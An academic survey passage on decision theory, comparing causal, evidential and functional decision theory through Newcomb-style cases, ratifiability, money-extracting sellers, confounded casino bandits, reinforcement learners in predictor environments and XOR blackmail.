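Suppose Paul thinks he is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 1% likely if he doesn't. He doubts that he will press, so his overall credence that he is a psychopath is 5%. CDT uses the 5%, which gives pressing a value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it recommends pressing. EDT uses the 95%, which gives pressing a value of −94.5. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational and reports that nearly everyone agrees.

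The example is awkward for causalists because many people who agree with CDT about the smoking lesion agree with EDT here. *Egan and Agents* explains the difference by what each act is evidence about. Susan's smoking would only give her evidence about a cancer that smoking does nothing to cause, whereas Paul's pressing would give him evidence about what pressing is about to cause. The paper proposes a modified EDT that uses the ordinary conditional probabilities unless the agent can tell in advance that they would mislead her, as they would in the smoking lesion. In that case, she sets them equal when choosing.

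Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to the existing case against CDT, and that if Newcomb's problem and its relatives don't already refute CDT, Egan's examples don't either. EDT and CDT disagree for the same reason in both sets of examples. But cases like the smoking lesion had persuaded Egan of CDT before the button case changed his mind, so the new examples clearly do carry separate weight for some people.

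### Ratifiability

One way to handle these cases is to require that a choice still look good once the agent has made it. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided on it:

U(A | she decides on A) ≥ U(B | she decides on A), for every alternative B

Two-boxing is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem, but neither act is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. Paul's options aren't ratifiable either, because deciding to press would convince him that he should refrain, and deciding to refrain would make him 99% sure that pressing is safe. If only ratifiable acts are rational, Paul can't act rationally.

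Randomising might help. In the version of Death in Damascus where the ride is free, deciding by a fair coin toss is ratifiable, because it leaves the man with no reason to prefer either city. If Death can't predict the toss, it also raises the man's chance of survival from 10% to 50%. But in a variant that Armendt takes from Paul Weirich, Death foresees that the man will randomise and comes to find him wherever he is.

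Even when there is a ratifiable act, it may not be the best one. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a player chooses one of three boxes after a demon with great predictive powers has filled them:

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

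A player who decides on the red box will wish she were taking the green one, and a player who decides on the green box will wish she were taking the transparent one. Only the transparent box is ratifiable. It pays £100, but nearly everyone who takes the red box gets £120. An evidentialist takes the red box and doesn't mind that the green one would have paid £10 more.

Causalists have their own reasons to reject the requirement. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, discusses Anil Gupta's example of someone with a strong urge to smoke. People inclined to smoke cigars would be slightly better off smoking cigarettes, and people inclined to smoke cigarettes would be slightly better off smoking cigars. Both groups would be far worse off abstaining. People inclined to abstain are slightly better off abstaining. Abstaining is therefore the only ratifiable choice, but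 it would be crazy for this person to abstain, because she is almost certainly in one of the groups it would harm.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Joyce's defence of CDT begins with a blackjack player who has not looked at one of her own cards. She could work out the best move from the cards she has seen, but it would be silly to act on the answer when she can look at the other card for free. Joyce thinks Paul would make the same mistake if he pressed the button as soon as he calculated that pressing is worth 4.5. The calculation gives him a reason to press, which makes him more likely to do so, and that is evidence that he is a psychopath. He should take this evidence into account before acting.

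Joyce uses Skyrms's model to describe what happens next. The agent works out the causal expected utility of each act, becomes more confident that she will choose the acts that look better than average, revises her beliefs about the world to match, and starts again. One possible rule for the second step is

new probability of A = old probability of A × U(A) / average utility

where the average weights each act's utility by its current probability, on a scale whose lowest value is zero. Paul starts out about 4.3% likely to press. The first round raises this to 4.4%, which makes him slightly more confident that he is a psychopath and pressing slightly less attractive. Later rounds bring him close to 8.6%. At that point, his credence that he is a psychopath is 1 in 11, both acts are worth 0, and he has no reason to change his mind any further. This is a deliberational equilibrium.

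So on Joyce's account, CDT permits Paul either to press or not to press after full deliberation. Joyce reaches the same conclusion about Egan's companion case, in which a woman is deciding whether to shoot a rival but has reason to think that people who shoot usually have a lesion that makes them miss. She will regret whichever act she chooses, but Joyce denies that this makes either act irrational. Before she chooses, she can't tell whether the regret would be justified, and her expected utilities already reflect the chance that it would be.

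Other causalists use the same model but draw slightly different conclusions. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. According to Armendt, Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be at equilibrium already and to perform a mixed act, an internal lottery whose odds match her credences about what she will do. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this often relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account. Armendt thinks that CDT needs no extra rule, because it gives correct advice at every moment based on what the agent then believes. On this view, if she has to stop before she reaches equilibrium, she should follow CDT's advice at that point. Armendt's practical suggestion is to "just pick", since deliberation takes time and the options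 end up tied.

Many people will still think that Paul must not press. Joyce accepts that the correlation makes no difference to the verdict, even at 99.9% or higher. In the shooting case, people who shoot nearly always miss, but people who refrain nearly always pass up a shot that would have hit, and these risks balance at equilibrium. Joyce attributes the contrary intuition to familiar biases, such as a preference for leaving things as they are. Armendt suspects that it comes from ending deliberation too soon, since someone who has just concluded that he will refrain has good evidence that pressing would be safe.

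The version of Death in Damascus with a costly ride is harder to explain away as a bias in favour of leaving things as they are. At equilibrium, the man thinks it 45% likely that the book names Aleppo, and staying and riding are both worth 45 to him, so Joyce's account allows him to pay for the ride. But 90% of the men die whether they ride or stay, and those who ride have also paid for a camel. A man who wanted to stay alive and save money would therefore choose to stay even without such a bias.

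Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if agents choose between intentions. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* derives unstable choices from a principle that orthodox CDT satisfies. The principle concerns any fact that the choice does not influence. If two acts are equally rational supposing the fact is false, then how they compare overall should depend only on how they compare supposing it is true. To avoid instability, a theory would have to give up this principle or one of the paper's other assumptions.

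### Selling boxes to a causal agent

Egan's argument depends on intuitions about strange cases. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) try to avoid relying on such intuitions by describing a case in which a causal agent loses money she could easily have kept. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

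Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing the money. He gets back an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, an average loss of 25 cents, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

CDT recommends buying a box. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted he would take nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

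Deliberating to an equilibrium doesn't protect the buyer. If he is equally inclined towards each box, he thinks each is at least 50% likely to be full, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents from buying either one. But whichever box he buys is 75% likely to be empty. A seller who deals with 1,000 such buyers can expect to make $250.

Causalists explain why two-boxers end up poor by saying that the million was never in the box. That explanation doesn't quite fit this buyer, who could have kept his dollar whatever the seller had predicted. Causalists can reply that $3 was usually available and he merely chose the wrong box, but he knew in advance that whichever box he chose would probably be the wrong one.

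Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The buyer will face the offer on Tuesday, and the seller has already made her prediction. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase as he would any other event he has to predict, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the 20 cents, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

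### Can a causal agent avoid the loss?

The seller doesn't need 75% accuracy, which matters because a causalist might deny that anyone could predict him that well. If her predictions are right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then thinks one of them is worth at least $1.01, while the box he takes is worth about 99 cents on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program whose code the seller had read, she could predict its choice perfectly.

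Tossing a coin would defeat the basic scheme, because the buyer would then find the money at least half the time. But CDT never recommends the coin over taking the better-looking box. It allows a coin toss only when the boxes look equally good, and then it also allows a predictable habit, such as always taking the first one. The seller could also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose, so CDT recommends choosing without it, which makes him predictable again. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, because if the buyer can't randomise, none of his three options is ratifiable.

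Another response is that an agent's choices at different times needn't fit together. Evidentialists can't object to this in general, because their own choices can conflict over time too. In the game with the coin and the light, Eva pays $2,000 not to see the light because she expects to make a bad choice if she sees it. But Oesterheld and Conitzer think the causal buyer's case is worse. An evidentialist who changes her mind after looking into a box has learned something, but the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday and loses no influence over anything. His view of the purchase changes only because it is a future choice on Monday and a present one on Tuesday.

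He could avoid paying the 20 cents by following on Tuesday whatever plan he would have made on Monday, since a plan to buy nothing is better than paying to cancel. But this doesn't help in the original case, where he makes only one decision, so the plan and the act are the same. CDT still recommends buying a box there.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they describe one way to avoid the loss and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The buyer could apply maximin to several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. Each box then looks like a bad buy on one of the sets, so he keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more on every set. But he must sometimes turn down both of two opposite bets, even though any single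 set of probabilities would favour at least one.

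## Can the agent find out whether the link exists, or break it?

Besides making estimates and examining herself, an agent who suspects a hidden link can experiment. If she decides by flipping a coin, her traits and habits no longer determine her choice. Comparing the outcomes of coin-flip choices with those of her ordinary choices may show what kind of link she faces.

### What a coin toss can do

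Medical researchers randomise for the same reason. Doctors may prescribe an expensive drug mostly to wealthy, well-nourished patients who would have recovered anyway, so the drug looks better in their records than it is. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives this example and notes that R. A. Fisher proposed randomisation to remove the influence of such factors, including those nobody has thought to record. Assigning the drug by coin flip stops wealth from affecting who gets it.

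The same thing happens in the smoking lesion case. On the earlier figures, the risk of cancer was 24.4% for people who chose to smoke and 8.7% for those who chose to abstain. If a coin decides who smokes, 20% of each group has the lesion, and the risk in each is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. If Susan smoked because the coin landed heads, she would learn nothing from that about whether she has the lesion, as long as the lesion doesn't affect people's willingness to toss the coin and obey it.

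If outcomes differ between smokers and abstainers when people choose for themselves, but not when smoking is assigned at random, that is a sign of a common cause. A causal agent cares about the randomised result. An evidential agent who will choose for herself also cares about the correlation among people like her, and a randomised trial can't show that she is wrong to do so.

The link is harder to break when it runs through a predictor. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, observe that most versions of Newcomb's problem don't let the player randomise in a way the predictor can't foresee. If the player tosses a coin to decide and the predictor can work out how it will land, the opaque box will still be full for nearly everyone who ends up taking one box. A predictor can also penalise randomising by leaving that box empty whenever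 it expects the player to toss a coin. A player who tosses one then gets either nothing or $1,000, an average of $500. Her final choice is no longer correlated with the prediction, but her decision to toss the coin is correlated with the box being empty.

Tossing a coin to break the link may not be worthwhile, even if the result is unforeseeable. The man in Death in Damascus gains from a toss because the link puts him at a disadvantage whichever city he picks. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box benefit from the link, so an evidential agent doesn't want to break it.

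### The greedy casino

Randomising has another drawback. *Counterfactual Randomization* (Forney and Bareinboim, 2018) describes it as a loss of information about the hidden factors. A person's inclination may be a clue to those factors, and someone who decides by coin toss doesn't use it.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl illustrate this with a casino that has two slot machines. Two things determine which machine a gambler is drawn to: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. Each is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the other, and gamblers don't realise that either affects them. The casino has worked out the pattern, and its machines can sense whether a gambler is drunk. It sets the chances of winning as follows:

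| Hidden factors | Gambler is drawn to | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10% of the time in half of cases and 20% in the other half, or 15% overall on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor, pay them to play a machine chosen at random, and record the results. Each machine's four payout rates average 30%, so the casino passes the test while paying its ordinary customers half the legal minimum.

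The two machines have the same rate in each set of data, 15% for someone watching the floor and 30% for the inspectors, so neither set gives a reason to prefer one machine. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also tried four standard learning algorithms, which did no better than choosing at random however long they ran.

But the two sets of data together show how to win. Among the people whom the inspectors send to machine 1, half would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time, just as they would on the floor. The other half wanted machine 2. If x is their chance of winning on machine 1, then

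0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × x

x = (0.30 − 0.075) / 0.5 = 0.45

The same calculation works for machine 2. A gambler who always plays the machine she doesn't feel like playing therefore wins 45% of the time, three times as often as one who follows her inclination. She can work this out without knowing that drink or lights are involved.

### Using an inclination as evidence

The general rule is to choose the act with the highest expected result given what one was inclined to do. If x is the inclination and Y is the result, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

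E(Y if a were done | the agent was inclined to do x)

Following the rule doesn't always mean resisting an inclination. If doctors have good hunches about their patients, then under the rule they should follow those hunches.

It is also compatible with both EDT and CDT. A causal agent who notices she is drawn to machine 1 should update her credences about how the machines will pay, and CDT then recommends machine 2. EDT also recommends machine 2, provided that once she knows her inclination, her final act gives her no further evidence about the hidden factors. The tickle defence makes the same assumption about Susan's desire to smoke. The casino case shows that an inclination can also be evidence about which act is better.

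In a second casino, gamblers who choose for themselves win more often on machine 1 (40%, against 15% on machine 2), but gamblers assigned at random win slightly more often on machine 2 (37.5%, against 35% on machine 1). The calculation above shows that people drawn to machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and people drawn to machine 2 would win 30% of the time on machine 1. Gamblers who go against their inclination would win 45% of the time overall, compared with 37.5% for those who always play machine 2, which looks better in the experiment.

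Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl adapted Thompson sampling to learn such a policy from experience. The standard method keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each machine, draws one rate at random from each range, and plays the machine with the higher draw. It therefore keeps trying a machine while its payout is uncertain, and stops once the machine is clearly worse. The adapted version keeps a separate estimate for each combination of inclination and machine. It takes its starting estimates from records of ordinary gamblers, who follow their inclinations, so it mainly has to learn what happens when gamblers go against them. It also reduces the draw for whichever machine looks worse, which speeds up learning.

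The researchers simulated 1,000 plays and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured regret, here the number of wins lost compared with a player who could see the hidden factors:

| Learner | Regret in the first casino | Regret in the second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Uses inclination as an extra observation | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also starts from ordinary gamblers' results and favours the leading machine | 0.94 | 4.71 |

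Most of the improvement comes from using the inclination. The two casinos are unusually favourable, because knowing the inclination is always enough to pick the better machine. If drunk and sober gamblers with the same inclination did best on different machines, no rule based on inclination could match a player who saw everything.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, develop this into a more general method. In the simplest version, the learner asks each person what she is about to do, then assigns her an act at random and records both. After enough trials, it assigns each person the act that has worked best for people with her intention. A more efficient version tries the acts that might still turn out to be best. With K acts and T plays, its regret is at most a constant times K√(T log T), so the average loss per play shrinks towards zero.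 In the first casino, a learner that ignores intentions keeps losing about 0.15 wins per play, however long it plays.

The method can be extended to sequences of decisions, where each act affects the next situation. In one example, a shop's software decides whether to restock, and the manager's intentions reflect things the software can't observe. The best policy is to ask what the manager intends and do the opposite, which beats any policy based on the stock level alone. A fully automatic system would lose the information in the manager's mistakes.

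It can be hard to decide which intention counts, because people change their minds. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee use the agent's last intention, which they record by interrupting her just before she acts. This works if she hasn't heard of the rule. A gambler who knows the rule may notice that she is drawn to machine 1, decide on machine 2, and then wonder whether her new intention is a reason to switch back. The casino's figures describe people who had never heard of the rule, so she should use the inclination she would have acted on without it, though after long deliberation she may no longer know what that was.

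### Does the rule need counterfactuals?

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl describe the 45% as a counterfactual, the rate at which people who chose machine 1 would have won if they had played machine 2. The statistician Philip Dawid (2022) doubts that decision-makers need such quantities. In his reply to Pearl on *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, he treats causal inference as predicting what would happen under a future intervention from the available data. He objects that counterfactual models assume, usually without argument, that certain hidden variables keep the same values in the real world and the imagined one.

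Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, apply this view to intentions. What a patient intends to do is a fact that exists before treatment, so a statistician can record it like age and then ask how patients with that intention fare under each treatment. They show how to combine observational and experimental data in this way, and in the casino the method gives the same 45%. They mainly argue against a later proposal by Pearl and others for choosing individual patients' treatments, calling it "dangerously misguided".

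The calculation needs strong assumptions under any interpretation. The inspectors' recruits must have the same mix of inclinations as ordinary gamblers. If 60% of the recruits sent to machine 1 had wanted to play it, the same 30% success rate would imply that the others won 52.5% of the time rather than 45%. People sent to the machine they wanted must also do as well as people who chose it. The subtraction works only with two options. With three machines, each machine's average would include two unknown success rates, so someone would have to record people's intentions before randomising.

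Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee reply that an intention is different from an ordinary observation such as age. An experimenter can still record age after assigning treatments, but random assignment normally replaces the person's own choice before anyone records it. This is a good reason to design experiments differently, but it doesn't show that the analysis needs counterfactuals. In the 2015 simulations, a learner that treated intention as an ordinary observation eliminated about 93% of the regret in the first casino. Dawid seems right that the gambler can do without counterfactuals, although they helped the researchers see which observation was missing.

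### What does a trial-and-error learner come to do?

In the casino, the machines respond to hidden facts about the gambler but not to her strategy. Bell and colleagues study environments where results also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act. In their example, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. An experiment comparing the two styles this way may well favour careful driving. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of these cars, so journeys will take longer and some of the safety benefit will disappear.

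The learners in their paper use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour. They are value-based, meaning that they estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate, while occasionally trying the others. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the large prize is 10 and the small one is 5. The predictor knows the learner's probability p of one-boxing, but not which act it will pick, and fills the box with probability p. The average rewards are:

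One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

Average for the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. Suppose the learner one-boxes 90% of the time. It earns an average of 9 when it one-boxes and 14 when it two-boxes, so it starts two-boxing more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both rewards fall, but two-boxing always earns 5 more than one-boxing. The learner ends up two-boxing every time and earning 5.

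Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, then every act that policy uses must have the highest expected reward given the policy itself. Such a policy is called ratifiable. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem, so the learner ends up acting like a causal decision theorist even though nobody programmed it to reason about causes. A learner that explores too little can settle on one-boxing without contradicting the theorem, because it may never find out that two-boxing pays more.

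The result is different if the predictor foresees the act itself. If the predictor is 90% accurate, one-boxing earns an average of 9 and two-boxing earns 6, and an ordinary learner will discover that one-boxing is better. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard learners facing a version of Newcomb's problem also found the choice with the highest expected utility. So which decision theory a learner will resemble depends both on its algorithm and on whether the predictor responds to the learner's acts or its policy.

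Every environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the agent's policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that nearly always takes the act it rates highest can't settle on an even mixture. It may spend half its days in each city over the long run, but on any given day Death knows where it will probably be. Learners that vary their choices more gradually often do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, they reliably learned the best policy, which is to go there with probability two thirds, if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough.

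Those learners fail in other environments too. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The learner could guarantee a draw by always playing rock. But while it does so, it learns that paper beats rock and switches to paper, then to scissors, and so on. The learners kept cycling in simulations, although Bell and colleagues haven't proved that this always happens. Bell and colleagues also constructed another problem in which a common type of learner almost surely never settles on any policy.

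A learner can also settle on a poor policy. Suppose two players following the same policy each get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing B is ratifiable because a player who tries A alone gets nothing. A learner that starts by choosing B may therefore never reach the better outcome, where both choose A.

One solution is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. In the Newcomb example, a learner that compared the totals given by 5 + 5p would choose p = 1 and always one-box. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results showing that such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those the learners consider. Aryal and colleagues' worst-case learner also evaluates policies directly. Evaluating whole policies is much harder when there are many of them, and Bell and colleagues leave open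 how practical it would be.

The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent whose goal is a high score from an overseer who calculates the expected value of its acts. An overseer who accepts EDT and hasn't looked in the opaque box will give one-boxing the higher score. Even a causal agent would then one-box, because one-boxing causes it to score higher. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, propose testing an agent in many environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent needs some ability to self-reflect to do well across them.

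### When testing doesn't help

All these methods need repetition. A Newcomb player who faces the boxes only once can't compare hundreds of her own choices. Tossing a coin might break the link, but it wouldn't show her whether there had been one. She can use other people's results, but only by assuming that they apply to her.

Even a large amount of data may not settle what an evidential agent should do. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she can see that there is a link by watching a few dozen players. But with the usual prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing if the box is full just 0.1 percentage points more often for one-boxers. If it is full about half the time overall, she would have to watch roughly two million people make each choice to measure the difference that precisely, so she can hardly ever rule out a weak link that still matters.

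Sometimes nobody can run the experiment that would break the link. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) point out in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* that it is often impossible or unethical to overrule a patient or doctor, so an algorithm can only recommend a treatment and see whether the patient takes it. Suppose half the patients are rich, have a wellbeing score of 1 and always take the treatment. The other half are poor, have a score of 0 and take it only when told to. The treatment lowers everyone's score by 0.25, and the algorithm recommends it at random half the time. People who take it average about 0.42 and people who don't average 0, so the harmful treatment looks beneficial. If we instead compare patients by what the algorithm recommended, they average 0.25 with a recommendation and 0.375 without one, so we correctly conclude that it is better not to recommend the treatment.

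But what patients actually do can still be informative. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, two algorithms that combined both kinds of information achieved 8.9 and 9.2 more survivals than random assignment, compared with 7.9 more for the best algorithm that ignored compliance.

The most serious problem is that the link may change in response to the test. The trial of careful driving gives the wrong answer because other drivers don't yet know the policy they will later exploit. Similarly, if the casino's managers noticed that gamblers had started playing against their inclinations, they could swap the payout rates of the two machines. Gamblers who resisted their inclinations would go back to winning 15% of the time, and the inspectors would still measure 30% on both machines.

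## What if the same reasoning is being run somewhere else?

The casino's managers could respond to the gamblers' new strategy only after noticing it. A good enough predictor can respond in advance, because it can work out what a player will conclude before she has done the reasoning. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives special status to this kind of link between a prediction and the reasoning it predicts. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares tell an agent to treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares presented the theory to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

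### From timeless to functional decision theory

Functional decision theory grew out of timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2010. Under the earlier theory, an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation that her thinking carries out.

In one argument, Yudkowsky imagines offering a causal agent two contracts. The first, offered before the predictor makes its forecast, binds her to take one box. She signs, because signing will cause the predictor to fill the box. The second, offered in the smoking lesion case, binds her never to smoke. She refuses, because signing wouldn't make cancer any less likely. So even a causal agent treats the two problems differently. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke, or one-box and abstain. Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which an agent one-boxes and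 smokes without needing a contract.

A causalist can answer that signing the first contract is valuable only before the predictor makes its forecast. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, signing is as useless as promising not to smoke. FDT therefore has to explain in what sense an earlier forecast depends on a later choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares do this with arithmetic.

### Two calculators and one sum

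Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each add 6,288 and 1,048. They may have different designs, but anyone who sees 7,336 on one screen can be almost sure that the other shows 7,336 too. The calculators agree because both compute the same function, even though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

The two calculators probably share some history, since their makers learned the same arithmetic. But a calculator from a distant alien civilisation would also show 7,336, despite sharing no history with them. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, so when a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the result in both ways. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, and buying a green one in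 Paris would leave the Tokyo one pink.

In Newcomb's problem, the player is like one calculator and the predictor's model of her is like the other. The model might be a computer simulation, notes on paper or a mental picture. It may contain errors, but these weaken the dependence without removing it, just as a calculator with an occasional fault still usually shows the right sum.

### Applying the formula to Newcomb's problem

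CDT evaluates an act by supposing do(A), which sets the agent's physical act from outside and leaves its causes alone. FDT moves the intervention back to the procedure that produces the act:

FDT value of A = Σ P(O | do(my procedure outputs A)) × V(O)

To use this formula, the agent needs a diagram with arrows for logical dependence as well as for causation. With a 99% accurate predictor, she reasons as follows:

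1. She sets the output of her procedure to "take one box".
2. She carries this output to every place where something computes the procedure. Her body takes one box. The predictor's model of her reaches the same answer, with a 1% chance of error, so the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. Whatever doesn't depend on the procedure stays as it was.
3. She works out the expected payoff, which is $990,000.
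4. She repeats the steps for "take both boxes". The box is now 99% likely to be empty, and the expected payoff is $11,000.

She takes one box. An evidential agent gets the same two figures by treating the act as evidence of what is in the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that a player who knows she follows FDT, and is therefore already 99% sure that the box is full, should take both. They say this means imagining that her procedure gives a new answer while the predictor's model of it still gives the old one, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 when the sum is still 7,336. They reject the dominance argument for the same reason, since it compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that causalists don't have to imagine anything impossible, because they can consider a situation in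 which the player's decision function outputs one-boxing and a fallible predictor got it wrong.

Levinstein and Soares sharpen the dispute with a variant of Death in Damascus in which the best option is causally dominated. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus, and Death goes wherever he predicted she would be. In either city, meeting him is worth 0 and escaping him is worth 1,000. On Olympus, meeting him is worth 500, because she gets to talk to the gods, and escaping him is worth −1, because of the climb. Whatever Death predicted, either city is better than Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death's predictions are always right, so people who choose a city get 0 and climbers get 500. Both FDT and EDT recommend climbing.

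### Correlations that FDT ignores

FDT and EDT give different advice when something is correlated with the choice but doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Suppose the predictor forecasts each player's choice only from a gene the player can't observe. Nearly all one-boxers have one version of the gene, and nearly all two-boxers have the other. An EDT agent takes one box, because doing so is good evidence that she has the one-boxers' version and that the box is therefore full. An FDT agent takes both, because a different output from her reasoning would change her act but not her gene, so the box is equally likely to be full either way. Levinstein and Soares reach the same verdict about a predictor who looks only at eye colour.

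FDT also recommends smoking in the smoking lesion case, but Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon that example. If everyone in the population had Susan's goals and followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. The example therefore has to assume that the statistics come from people who decide differently and that Susan doesn't know this.

In another of their examples, an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would have, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check-up. If she is convinced that she normally takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence of a cosmic ray, and she would expect a net loss of $900. EDT therefore recommends the $1, while CDT and FDT recommend the $100. An evidentialist can blame the agent's strange belief, since EDT recommends the $100 to someone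 who expects to take it. But an agent who starts with the strange belief and follows EDT will take the $1, which makes the belief true.

### A letter about termites

A case called XOR blackmail doesn't depend on any strange belief. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she will pay. (Logicians write "exactly one of the two" as XOR.) The letter explains this rule. If the predictor is never wrong, there are four possibilities:

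| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose the letter arrives. If she pays, the house must be free of termites and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. The tickle defence doesn't change this recommendation, because the rule links her response to the termites however well she knows her own motives. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't change it either, since she will still prefer paying after she decides to pay.

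FDT recommends refusing. The output of her procedure determines which column of the table she is in, but has no influence on the row. If t is the probability of termites before any letter arrives, the values are:

Pay: −$1,000,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t)

Refuse: −$1,000,000 × t

Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − t). The calculation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts $1,000 for a payer even if no letter comes, so the difference there is exactly $1,000, but refusing is still better.

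Suppose 10% of houses have termites. Of 1,000 owners who would pay, 900 receive a letter and pay $1,000 each, while the other 100 have termites and receive no letter. Of 1,000 owners who would refuse, only the 100 with termites receive a letter. Both groups have 100 infested houses, but the payers have also lost $900,000 to the predictor. EDT compares only the people who receive letters, among whom payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. That comparison is misleading about which habit makes people richer, because the predictor sends letters to payers whose houses are sound and to refusers whose houses are infested.

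CDT also recommends refusing, because paying can't remove termites. But a CDT agent who has refused thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost $1,001,000. The predictor's letter would then have been false. An FDT agent thinks that if she were going to pay, the letter would not have come.

An evidentialist can defend paying by pointing out that the letter has arrived, and everyone who pays at this point turns out to have no termites. But before the letter arrives, being willing to pay is no evidence about termites, so she would commit herself to refusing. She changes her mind when she opens the letter, even though she already knew what it would say.

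### A cause that bypasses the agent's reasoning

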